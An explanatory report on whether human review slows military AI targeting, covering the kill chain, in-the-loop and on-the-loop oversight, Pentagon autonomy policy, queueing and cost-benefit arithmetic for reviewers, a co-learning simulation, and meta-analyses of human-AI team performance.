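# Does human oversight slow military AI, and can human-machine teaming give both speed and control?

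## What speed, control and human-machine teaming mean here

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video for vehicles, rank possible targets, draft plans and, in some weapons, home in on a target and strike it. Human oversight means that people check what the machine proposes and approve or stop it. Suppose software proposes a missile launcher as a target within seconds of an image arriving, and nobody may fire until an officer approves. The launcher may drive off during a ten-minute check, but it is hard to see what the officer's approval adds if she spends only two seconds on it.

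Some people conclude that human review, a person's check of a machine's output before or after anyone acts on it, is now the bottleneck. Others argue that good human-machine teaming, in which people and machines each do part of a task and exchange information, can give both speed and control. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "speed", "control" and "in the loop" each have several meanings.

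### From finding a target to striking it

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American doctrine usually lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means noticing something that might be a target, such as a warm shape under trees in infrared video. Analysts fix it by working out what it is and exactly where it is. They then track it so they still know its position when a weapon is ready. In the target step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and check the strike against the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's orders on when it may fire). Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the strike. Engaging means carrying it out. Afterwards analysts assess the damage, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

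Formal approval happens in the fourth step, but people make judgments in all six, and AI can be used in any of them. Software that searches video speeds up finding a target, but it doesn't by itself help the officer who has to estimate how many people are in the building next door.

Much of this software is decision support, which proposes or ranks targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. The Pentagon's Project Maven started this way in 2017. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's algorithms pick out objects of interest in drone footage faster than analysts can, and people decide what to do about them. By contrast, the US Defense Department's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose its own targets and attack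 them with no more input from an operator. The Navy's Phalanx gun and the Army's Patriot missile battery can both do this under defined conditions, and both long predate modern machine learning.

One way to distinguish decision support from an autonomous weapon is by what happens if the person does nothing. Nobody fires with decision support, whereas an autonomous weapon that is already running goes ahead with the strike. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, similarly distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The distinction holds only if the person really decides. An officer who approves every proposal on sight has left the decision to the software, even if the manual calls it decision support.

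### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about oversight usually sort systems by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts with no person approving or watching each action. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an article on the front line in Ukraine, divides weapons in much the same way.

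A person who decides slowly delays a strike only if they are in the loop, so the complaint that oversight slows AI down is mostly about keeping people in the loop. Moving them onto the loop removes this delay, but they may then react too slowly to stop a mistake.

Whether a person is "in", "on" or "outside" the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to whatever is ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes steering and deciding when to switch the system on, but on the loop if it includes only managing speed and distance. The right label is also unclear for the uncrewed combat aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted fighters, where the pilot "calls plays" and the aircraft works out how to carry them out. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer,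 makes the more basic objection that the labels set no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, so someone who only clicks a button can count as in the loop just as much as someone who studies the decision for an hour.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document. Its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future that foresees a move from "human in the loop" systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put humans on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the chapter concerns the future and the reply concerns the present, but the reply leaves open which decisions count as critical.

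### Approval is not yet control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The last, the ethicist Joe Chapa, had published an essay in 2024 asking people to stop saying "human in the loop". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the central point of the testimony, that a person's approval may not amount to control. Control also takes information, time and the ability to challenge what the machine proposes.

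Each of these can be missing even when the approval step remains. An officer who receives only a set of coordinates and a confidence score has nothing to check the score against. Adding the video doesn't help if she has only four seconds to watch it. With ten minutes she can form her own view, but that makes no difference if her commander expects a fixed number of approvals a day and treats each refusal as a failure, so the ability to challenge has to include the authority to refuse.

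No witness spoke for the Defense Department, and the testimony is best read as an account of what control requires. It doesn't establish how often approval falls short in practice. That is hard to measure, because a reviewer who approves 99 proposals out of 100 may be checking a reliable machine carefully or missing the errors of a bad one. Telling which requires an independent check of how many of the 100 were wrong. In such cases, researchers look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to report.

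### Latency, throughput and accuracy

"Speed" can mean at least two things: latency, the time one decision takes from input to action, and throughput, the number of decisions completed per hour. An analyst who needs ten minutes to check a proposed target has a latency of ten minutes and a throughput of six targets an hour. Ten such analysts working in parallel can check 60 targets an hour, but each target still takes ten minutes. Hiring more reviewers therefore raises throughput but doesn't help against a missile that arrives in 30 seconds.

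When proposals arrive faster than people can review them, they wait, and the wait adds to latency. Suppose software proposes 100 targets an hour and ten analysts can review 60, with each review taking 10 minutes. After an hour, 40 proposals are waiting. The next one to arrive will wait about 40 minutes, so its latency is about 50 minutes, although no analyst has slowed down. People who call human review a bottleneck often mean this kind of backlog. A single urgent decision that a person can't make fast enough is a different problem and has different solutions.

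Reports from war tend to give throughput. A Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that the US used AI on 2,000 targets in 96 hours during its 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 21 an hour. That figure doesn't show how long a person spent on each target or how many were the right ones.

Accuracy, meaning whether the targets were right, has to be measured separately. A reviewer can approve a false target or reject a real one, and time pressure may increase one error more than the other. It also matters whose accuracy a study reports, because the machine alone, the person alone and the two together can score differently. A good machine paired with a good reviewer won't necessarily be more accurate than either one alone.

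Some reform proposals address latency directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal strike, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defensive systems. One person working at that minimum could still approve 720 strikes an hour. The rule would guarantee a little time to decide, but not the information or the authority to refuse. The group hopes to address those gaps in part by certifying systems before the military buys them.

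### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This design requirement does not require a human in the loop, because it covers autonomous weapons, which by definition need no further intervention once someone has activated them. A commander who studies the area, sets limits on where and when the weapon may fire, and then switches it on may already have exercised the required judgment.

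The directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only proposes targets seems to fall under this exclusion, and DiNapoli finds a gap in the regulation of AI used to develop targets. The law of war still binds an officer who approves a target the software proposes, but the department's best-known sentence on human judgment may not cover that software.

The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023, according to The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that neither version explains "appropriate levels". There is a case for the vagueness, since no single fixed standard would suit both a gun defending a ship against missiles, which leaves seconds for judgment, and a planned strike on a bridge, which leaves days. American diplomats have taken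 the same position abroad, and they again declined to accept fixed thresholds at talks in Geneva in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The drawback is that nobody can test whether a given system complies. Putting the phrase into law would not solve this problem. A bill announced in July in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) uses the same words, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that a Senate proposal also does not specify what the judgment would consist of.

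In the department's AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for adopting AI at "wartime speed" as part of an approach he describes as "AI-first". The directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment appears to remain in force, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the January memo "apparently removed" it. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, which still describes the existing policy in the present tense. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called the update pending in late July. The 90 days ran out in early September, but no new version appears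 to have come out, and Oliverio's report on the September hearing treats the 2023 text as still in force. An unpublished revision is possible, given how the department handled its targeting doctrine.

The directive requires that weapons leave room for human judgment, without saying how much, and the strategy presses the whole department to adopt AI quickly. The two don't flatly contradict each other, but the department can satisfy both at once only if speed and control are compatible.

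### Three versions of the "false dilemma" claim

People who call the choice between speed and control a false dilemma may mean any of three things:

1. The assistance claim: people with AI are faster than people without it.
2. The free-review claim: adding human review to an AI system costs no time that matters.
3. The improvement claim: human review makes the system better, and so faster, over time.

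Evidence for the assistance claim can't settle the free-review claim, though it is often used that way. In an invented example, analysts working by hand need four hours to find a missile launcher, and an officer needs ten more minutes to approve the strike. If software cuts the search to one minute, the total falls from 250 minutes to 11, and the assistance claim is true by a wide margin. But without the officer's review, the total would be one minute. The review's share of the total time has risen from 4% to about 91%.

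Whether those ten minutes matter depends on how long the launcher stays put. If it stays for an hour, they don't matter, and the claim that review is free is true. If it drives off after five minutes, the target is lost because of the review. The comparison between 250 minutes and 11 is the same in both cases and doesn't isolate the effect of review, because nobody ran the software without the officer. A test of the claim has to compare the same AI system with and without human review and state how long the opportunity or threat lasts.

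The improvement claim needs evidence collected over time. A reviewer who rejects a false target prevents one bad strike but doesn't change the model that proposed the target. To change the model, someone has to record the correction, check that it was right and use it in retraining, which updates the model with new or corrected examples. The new version then has to do better on cases it hasn't seen. Even then, greater accuracy doesn't reduce review latency if the officer still spends ten minutes on each launcher. The system becomes faster if reviewers can safely spend less time on each proposal, or if crews have fewer failed strikes to repeat.

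## The arguments on when human review costs time

A person's check always takes some time, but the free-review claim is that this time doesn't matter. Most people who attack or defend the claim have measured nothing and reason from assumptions about how long a check takes, how fast cases arrive and how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Simple arithmetic can show which assumptions the conclusion depends on, but not which of them hold in a real headquarters.

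### The case for a trade-off

The bluntest argument that human review slows combat decisions comes from an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, separate from its article on Ukraine. The essay uses the OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. According to the essay, AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An enemy willing to remove the person would run its own cycle orders of magnitude faster.

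The claim covers only decisions in which the speed gap between attacker and defender settles the outcome. The essay accepts that people add real value in planning, logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. Its most concrete evidence comes from network defense, where an industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects an hour later in 2026 and a minute by 2028. A ten-minute check of a proposed patch would take up 0.7% of a day or 17% of an hour, but it would finish too late to stop an attack that comes within a minute. The hour and the minute are only projections, and the tracker measures the time to the first attack anywhere, so any particular network may have longer.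 Still, the trend weakens the case that a ten-minute delay is always short enough to ignore.

According to the essay, the value of review also depends on what the reviewer does with her ten minutes. If she redoes the AI's analysis, the AI has saved little time, but if she merely signs off, she still slows the system down and adds little safety. In one of the essay's examples, which doesn't involve AI, Microsoft used American "digital escorts" to satisfy Pentagon limits on foreign access to sensitive systems. The escorts often didn't understand the changes they were entering for more skilled engineers in China, and more time wouldn't have helped them much.

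This dilemma doesn't always hold, because checking an answer often takes far less time than finding it. An analyst might need a day to find one launcher in 10,000 images, but half a minute to confirm it in the image the software picked out. The dilemma does hold when the output is a ranked list built from intercepted signals, imagery and records of people's movements. An officer can look at the top ten entries, but she can't tell whether the ranking is right or what the software left off the list. Eli Talbert, writing in War on the Rocks in January 2026, calls this the triage trap. To protect human judgment, he wants doctrine to require such systems to show competing hypotheses and alternative targets "even at the cost of speed".

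Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect human review to have a drawback other than lost time. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (Hill and Gerras, 2024) uses a scene from the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. They fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths and hats. The supervisor returns, sees no unwrapped chocolates, and orders the belt to go faster.

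Hill and Gerras predict that officers in a fast kill chain will improvise in much the same way. Some will bundle decisions, approving a package of AI recommendations without looking at each one. This moves them onto the loop, although everyone still describes them as in the loop. Others will defer to the AI and skip required checks. Officers may also change the system's settings without permission, for instance by cutting the information on screen or letting the AI handle more cases automatically. In each case the backlog clears and the approval times look good. If Hill and Gerras are right, a short review time in a combat record is not evidence that proper review takes little time, because the officers may have gained speed by giving up control.

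The essay is a prediction supported by psychology, a sitcom and a few Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender, a program that selected targets in Gaza. Hill and Gerras think military AI that makes lethal decisions without human intervention is "probably inevitable", and in the last part of their series they call for arms control to deal with it. Two of their colleagues, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, draw on many rounds of wargames and worry about the same pressure, but they blame the pace of the machines and think the army should slow it down. On the college's War Room podcast, they warned against letting machines rush people into decisions.

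Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-moment override is the least reliable way to fix a targeting system's errors. If intelligence links a threat to a white van and gives few other details, a white van spotted by a drone may hold explosives or a family. A rule that makes soldiers quicker to fire will stop more bombs but kill more families. Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should settle that trade-off beforehand and build it into the system, because a tired operator with seconds to decide won't make it consistently. He would have people set the limits in advance and watch at the front for signs that the whole system is going wrong, rather than approve each strike.

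One objection is that combat is too novel for a model to have learned it. Santoro replies that if a model trained on extensive operational data can't handle a situation, a single stressed person is unlikely to do better. Even if that is true on average, a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still catch many of its mistakes if she makes hers on different cases. Santoro's argument is strongest when, as he specifies, the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". That condition doesn't hold if, for example, an officer has just spoken to a patrol at the scene and has information the model lacks.

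The condition can also fail in the other direction. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters at the same place, so he authorised his men to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His review failed because all the inputs agreed, and reviewing them for longer might have changed nothing. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, though he grants that autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings such as the open ocean. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the sensors might have helped him, in which case it would have supported his review while he made the decision.

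### The case for redesign

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts much of this. He writes that Western militaries can't keep their current standard of oversight and also use AI targeting at machine speed, but he disagrees with the Cipher Brief essay about what follows from that. He argues that governments should agree now which judgments stay human and then rebuild the review around them, with AI finding precedents for the commander and challenging each recommendation. Oversight of that kind could be better than today's and still keep pace.

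His example shows why he thinks a legal check, which software might one day do, isn't enough. Intelligence has located an enemy commander in a compound, and a strike would be lawful. But the compound is near an important cultural site, and the commander is in touch with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. The commander then prepares to leave for an unknown destination. Delay may mean losing him, but a strike would probably end the talks. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser addresses "could we strike?" and a policy adviser addresses "should we?" Only the policy question is hard here, and identifying the target more accurately wouldn't answer it.

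In the same War on the Rocks article, Summers concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning "can consume precisely the time these systems save". He also accepts that people defer too readily to sophisticated systems, and he treats solving both problems as a requirement of good design. That is a reasonable programme of work, but he reports no test of a design that solves them, so his article makes fast and careful oversight plausible without showing that anyone has achieved it. He also expects that governments will have to trust the technology more than they do now, and a commander who relies on an AI critic has one more machine output to trust or check.

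The idea that speed and human control are a false choice is at least ten years old. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, used "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play on the same side, as a model, and in 2016 he gave an article the subtitle "The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation". Chess is a favourable example on speed, because the opponent has to wait for your move, whereas an enemy in war can act several times while a staff is still deciding. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, suspect that in important kinds of fighting AI will direct groups of people, and not the other way round. Such a team could be very fast, but it would be odd to call that human control.

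More recent defenders tend to promise both benefits. Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* forecasts "faster, more accurate strategic decisions" from commanders who work with AI. If the comparison is with commanders who have no AI, this repeats the assistance claim and doesn't address how much time the commander's involvement adds. James Ryseff, writing in War on the Rocks in November 2024, makes the harder comparison with AI alone, citing the finding that badly matched human-machine teams can do worse than the AI would by itself. If this were true of military teams, the Pentagon would have to choose between unsupervised AI and a loss of combat advantage. He thinks it can avoid that choice by teaching people how to work with the machines. On his view, only bad teams force the choice, so his claim depends on how many teams are good.

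US Army Cyber Command seems to have combined speed with some human review. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in a speech that all its AI agents work with a human in the loop. He also said that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Both statements may well be true, but nobody can redo six months of analysis in two days, so the people in the loop must be checking less than the full work. Eubank didn't say what they check. He said a governance board decides which tasks the agents may do unsupervised, so the command evidently sees a benefit in removing people from some tasks.

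### A fixed check in a shrinking chain

In the earlier launcher example, the officer's review took up a growing share of the total time because software shortened the search. The same ten-minute review is 1.4% of a 12-hour kill chain, but 67% of a 15-minute chain in which AI has cut all the other steps to five minutes. In general, if the review takes *r* minutes and everything else takes *o* minutes, the review's share is *r* / (*r* + *o*), which approaches 100% as *o* approaches zero.

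Removing the ten-minute review would barely shorten the 12-hour chain, but it would make the 15-minute chain three times as fast. As long as the review stays, no improvement in the software can bring the total below ten minutes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job you don't speed up limits the speed of the whole.

This is roughly the ceiling described in the Cipher Brief essay, and some military work may already be near it. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, the Pentagon launched a tool called Agent Network in June 2026 that scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. If the options appear in ten seconds and the commander thinks for ten minutes, her thinking takes up 98% of the time. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*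 quotes an officer who says an AI tool cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. If a supervisor then spent one minute reviewing each report, that review would take up about 5% of the total time without the tool and 40% with it.

Many units are far from the point where human review limits their speed. In War on the Rocks' *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade*, a soldier from the 82nd Airborne Division describes how his brigade relayed targets around the time of its 2026 deployment for the Iran campaign. Junior paratroopers watched drone video, wrote grid references in notebooks and read them aloud through several command posts, and each handoff added delay. In a brigade like this one, the delay comes from people relaying information rather than from human oversight, and those people could be removed from the chain without losing any human judgment.

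Even if human review takes up a large share of the total time, the delay may matter little if the target stays put long enough. Calculating that share shows only where any remaining delay comes from.

### Queues form below full capacity

The brigade also tried "quick-fire" channels, which let observers skip the intermediate command posts and send missions straight to the firing units. More traffic then reached those units, where the same people had to process it. Speeding up the early steps can lengthen the wait at a later one, even when the reviewers there nominally have enough capacity.

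Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why. Take one reviewer who averages one case a minute, with cases arriving at random. In the simplest standard model, the mean time a case spends in the system, waiting plus review, is

mean time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

If a reviewer spends an average of one minute on each case and a case arrives every two minutes on average, she is busy half the time, and the mean time from a case's arrival to her decision is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 minutes. At 0.9 cases a minute, she is busy 90% of the time and the mean rises to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 minutes, nine of which the case spends waiting. At 0.99 cases a minute, the mean is 100 minutes.

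Cases wait because they arrive unevenly. Three may arrive in one minute and none in the next two, and the reviewer can't use the quiet minutes to work ahead. The model also assumes that review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly one minute, the mean at 90% load would fall from 10 minutes to 5.5. Battle conditions probably raise the mean, because one enemy attack can produce dozens of alerts at once, which bunches cases more than random arrivals would. The averages also apply only once the queue has run long enough to settle, so they may not mean much for a short engagement.

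The formula also makes Hill and Gerras's prediction easier to believe. If a reviewer at 90% load halves her average review time from one minute to 30 seconds, the mean time per case, including the wait, falls from 10 minutes to about 55 seconds. Few other changes she could make would reduce the delay as much, and nobody watching the queue would see the loss in review quality.

The obvious alternative is to add a second reviewer. If 0.9 cases arrive a minute and two people share one queue, the mean time drops from 10 minutes to about 75 seconds, and each reviewer still spends a full minute on a case. For ten reviewers who share a queue and are each busy 90% of the time, the mean is about 1 minute 40 seconds, because all ten rarely get stuck at once. Summers divides a day by a thousand strikes to get 86 seconds per decision, but ten reviewers working in parallel would each have over 14 minutes.

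Adding reviewers can remove the wait for a review, but not the minute the review itself takes. It also doesn't help much when decisions depend on each other. Two officers working in parallel might each approve a strike that would be acceptable alone, but the two strikes together would cut off a hospital's power. Someone then has to review both strikes, so decisions wait in a single queue again. Extra reviewers also need training and the authority to refuse. If they all rely on the same misleading information, they are likely to make the same mistake.

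### When a check is worth its delay

Speed is only half of the question, since a slow review may still be worth having. For each proposal the machine makes, a review pays for itself if

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

is greater than

share of proposals that are correct but wrongly rejected × cost of losing one + cost of the delay.

For example, suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 5% of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the right ones. Her superiors judge a wrongful strike to be ten times as bad as letting a real target go. She prevents 30 wrongful strikes, which they would count as equal to 300 lost targets, and rejects 19 real targets. Her review is worth having unless the delay lets more than 281 of the remaining 931 real targets escape, or about 30%. The table shows how that limit changes under different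 assumptions, with wrong rejections fixed at 2%.

| Proposals that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrongful strike compared with a lost target | Real targets the delay may lose before review stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10 times as bad | 30% |
| 5% | 10% | 10 times as bad | 3% |
| 1% | 60% | 10 times as bad | 4% |
| 1% | 60% | 100 times as bad | 60% |

All of these inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A reviewer who approves everything provides no benefit to offset any delay, which is the Cipher Brief essay's complaint about signing off. Review also becomes harder to justify as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. The essay says these errors are already becoming rarer, but gives no figures. The acceptable delay depends heavily on how bad an error would be. In the last row, a commander who thinks a strike on a school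 is a hundred times as bad as a missed launcher should tolerate a great deal of delay even with very good software.

Santoro wants doctrine to settle that weighting in advance. He is right that somebody always chooses it, even if only by setting a confidence threshold in the software. Summers's compound is a difficult case for him because the harm of ending secret talks isn't on the same scale as the harm of losing one commander, and nobody could have entered it as a setting the year before. The machine also made no mistake by its own standards, since it found the right man and the strike was lawful. Counting only misidentified targets as errors will therefore undervalue the reviewer.

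The share of errors a reviewer catches almost certainly depends on how long the reviewer has, but the inequality treats it as fixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automation bias gets worse as decision times shrink. The political theorist Elke Schwarz similarly says in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it, and she calls such tensions "intractable". If they are right, a commander who shortens the review to reduce delay may be moving from the table's first row to its second, where review is hardly worth having. Neither settles the empirical question of how fast the share falls. A design that let reviewers catch 60% of errors in 30 seconds would strongly support Summers's view.

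The inequality also omits some benefits of review. A reviewer's corrections may improve later versions of the software, and a named officer gives investigators someone to question after a bad strike. Both are reasons to keep a review even when it takes more time than it saves on individual strikes.

### A simulation of people and AI learning together

The arguments so far treat the reviewer and the software as unchanging, but supporters of human-machine teaming expect both to improve as they work together. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried to model this with system dynamics, a method that uses equations to simulate how the quantities in a system change over time.

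Their model has six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust in the AI, the authority she delegates to it, and her mental workload. Feedback from each partner teaches the other. The equation for the AI's authority gives the flavour, with the weights that Maathuis and Cools chose:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

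In the one hypothetical case tested, a planning team has an hour to judge whether a cyberattack on a coastal city's air-defence network would be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians wouldn't be excessive compared with the military advantage. The person starts with an expertise of 0.50 and the AI with a competence of 0.40. Trust is 0.40, shared awareness is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35. For about the first half-hour, the person and the AI learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the hour, so the team has to delay, abandon or redo the plan.

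No person or AI system took part. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model works because it behaves as doctrine would suggest, for example by reducing the AI's authority under uncertainty. But they wrote that behaviour into the equation above, where uncertainty has a minus sign. The result also isn't evidence that control reduces combat power, because the model assumes that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so restraining the AI automatically lowers the score.

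One such choice, the sign of a term in the workload equation, determines whether delegating to the AI relieves or burdens the reviewer, which is a large part of what the two camps disagree about. Maathuis and Cools describe the term as the relief that autonomy brings, but as printed, the equation makes workload grow faster when the AI has more authority. This may be a mistake, or it may reflect their separate assumption that a more autonomous AI needs more supervision.

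A simulation like this is still useful because its builders have to state how they think trust, workload and authority affect each other, and because it can show that a plausible set of rules produces unexpected results. It can't show that real officers lose trust at the assumed rate, or that the 44% figure would hold with a different starting value. The model also doesn't measure how long a decision takes with and without a person, which is necessary to test whether human review adds time. Maathuis and Cools leave validation in other military contexts to future work. They do cite an experiment with people, in which Karel van den Bosch and colleagues used a simulated urban search-and-rescue task to help human-robot teams learn together. The people came to understand their robot partners better, but the teams didn't necessarily perform better.

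## Laboratory experiments on people checking automated advice

Experiments can measure how often a reviewer catches a machine's mistakes, which simulations have to assume. Experimenters usually give people a task, show them software advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and score their answers. Comparing people with and without the software tests only whether it helps them. To find out whether the reviewer adds anything, experimenters also have to score the software alone, which many don't do.

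### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. It combined tests with different scoring by using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

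People working with AI outscored people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would outscore about 74% of people working alone. But the pairs scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as when an officer reviews a proposed target.

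The kind of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than their better member when they had to choose from a fixed set of options (by 0.27), and slightly better when they had to create something open-ended (by 0.19, which could be due to chance). Approving or rejecting a target is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a course of action, a plan that states which forces do what and when, is closer to open-ended work. Results varied so much between experiments that little can be inferred from either average about any particular military system.

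The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and found the same pattern. The repeat is useful because AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so the earlier problems could easily have come from old software. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the experiments and extract the results, which came from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people without it, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, this time by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone.

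The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, which they call a sanity check, so their exact figures are less reliable than those from 2024. Still, they found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of papers. The confidence intervals for the two shortfalls overlap, so the newer pairs may be no worse than the older ones, but there is no sign that better AI has fixed the problem.

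The 2024 review found that when the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone. That gain now looks less certain. In the newer experiments, pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. Some gain may remain, but it's probably smaller with generative AI.

### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Suppose a person and a machine each label the same aircraft as friendly or enemy. When they agree, the pair gives the same answer either would have given alone, so any gain or loss from pairing them must come from cases where they disagree.

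A reviewer can improve on the machine only if her errors differ from the machine's. If she misjudges exactly the same aircraft, they never disagree, and more time to look doesn't help. The Ranger platoon in Afghanistan had this problem when every source pointed to the same wrong location.

The person checking the machine's advice also has to know when to doubt it. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair's accuracy is exactly the average of her accuracy and the machine's, which is lower than that of the more accurate member. The pair does better than that member only if she settles disagreements correctly more often than she would by always siding with that member.

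In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people lowered an AI's accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

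If the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI over the hotel reviews correctly, compared with 69% if they had always believed the AI. On the same assumption, they settled about 86% of the disagreements over the birds correctly, compared with 61% if they had always believed themselves. The bird-watchers seem to have had some sense of which photographs the AI had got wrong.

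Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This hypothesis is plausible, but tasks that suit people may differ from tasks that suit AI in other ways.

In a headquarters the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer and decides whether to overrule it. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Then

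accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and she improves on the machine only if

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

This is the earlier test of whether a check is worth its delay, assuming no delay and that both kinds of error are equally bad. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the check is worthwhile only if the person checking is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, or more than 99 times as likely if the machine is right 99% of the time.

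Reviewers therefore need to be more discerning as machines improve, but may pay less attention. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

The required ratio is much lower if a wrongful strike is much worse than letting a real target go. Suppose 90% of proposed targets are real and a wrongful strike is ten times as bad. The reviewer then does more good than harm if *c* / *w* is above 0.9, rather than 9. She could be worth having even if she makes the pair less accurate than the machine alone, because the mistakes she adds are mostly the less serious kind. An experiment that counts all errors equally won't show this benefit.

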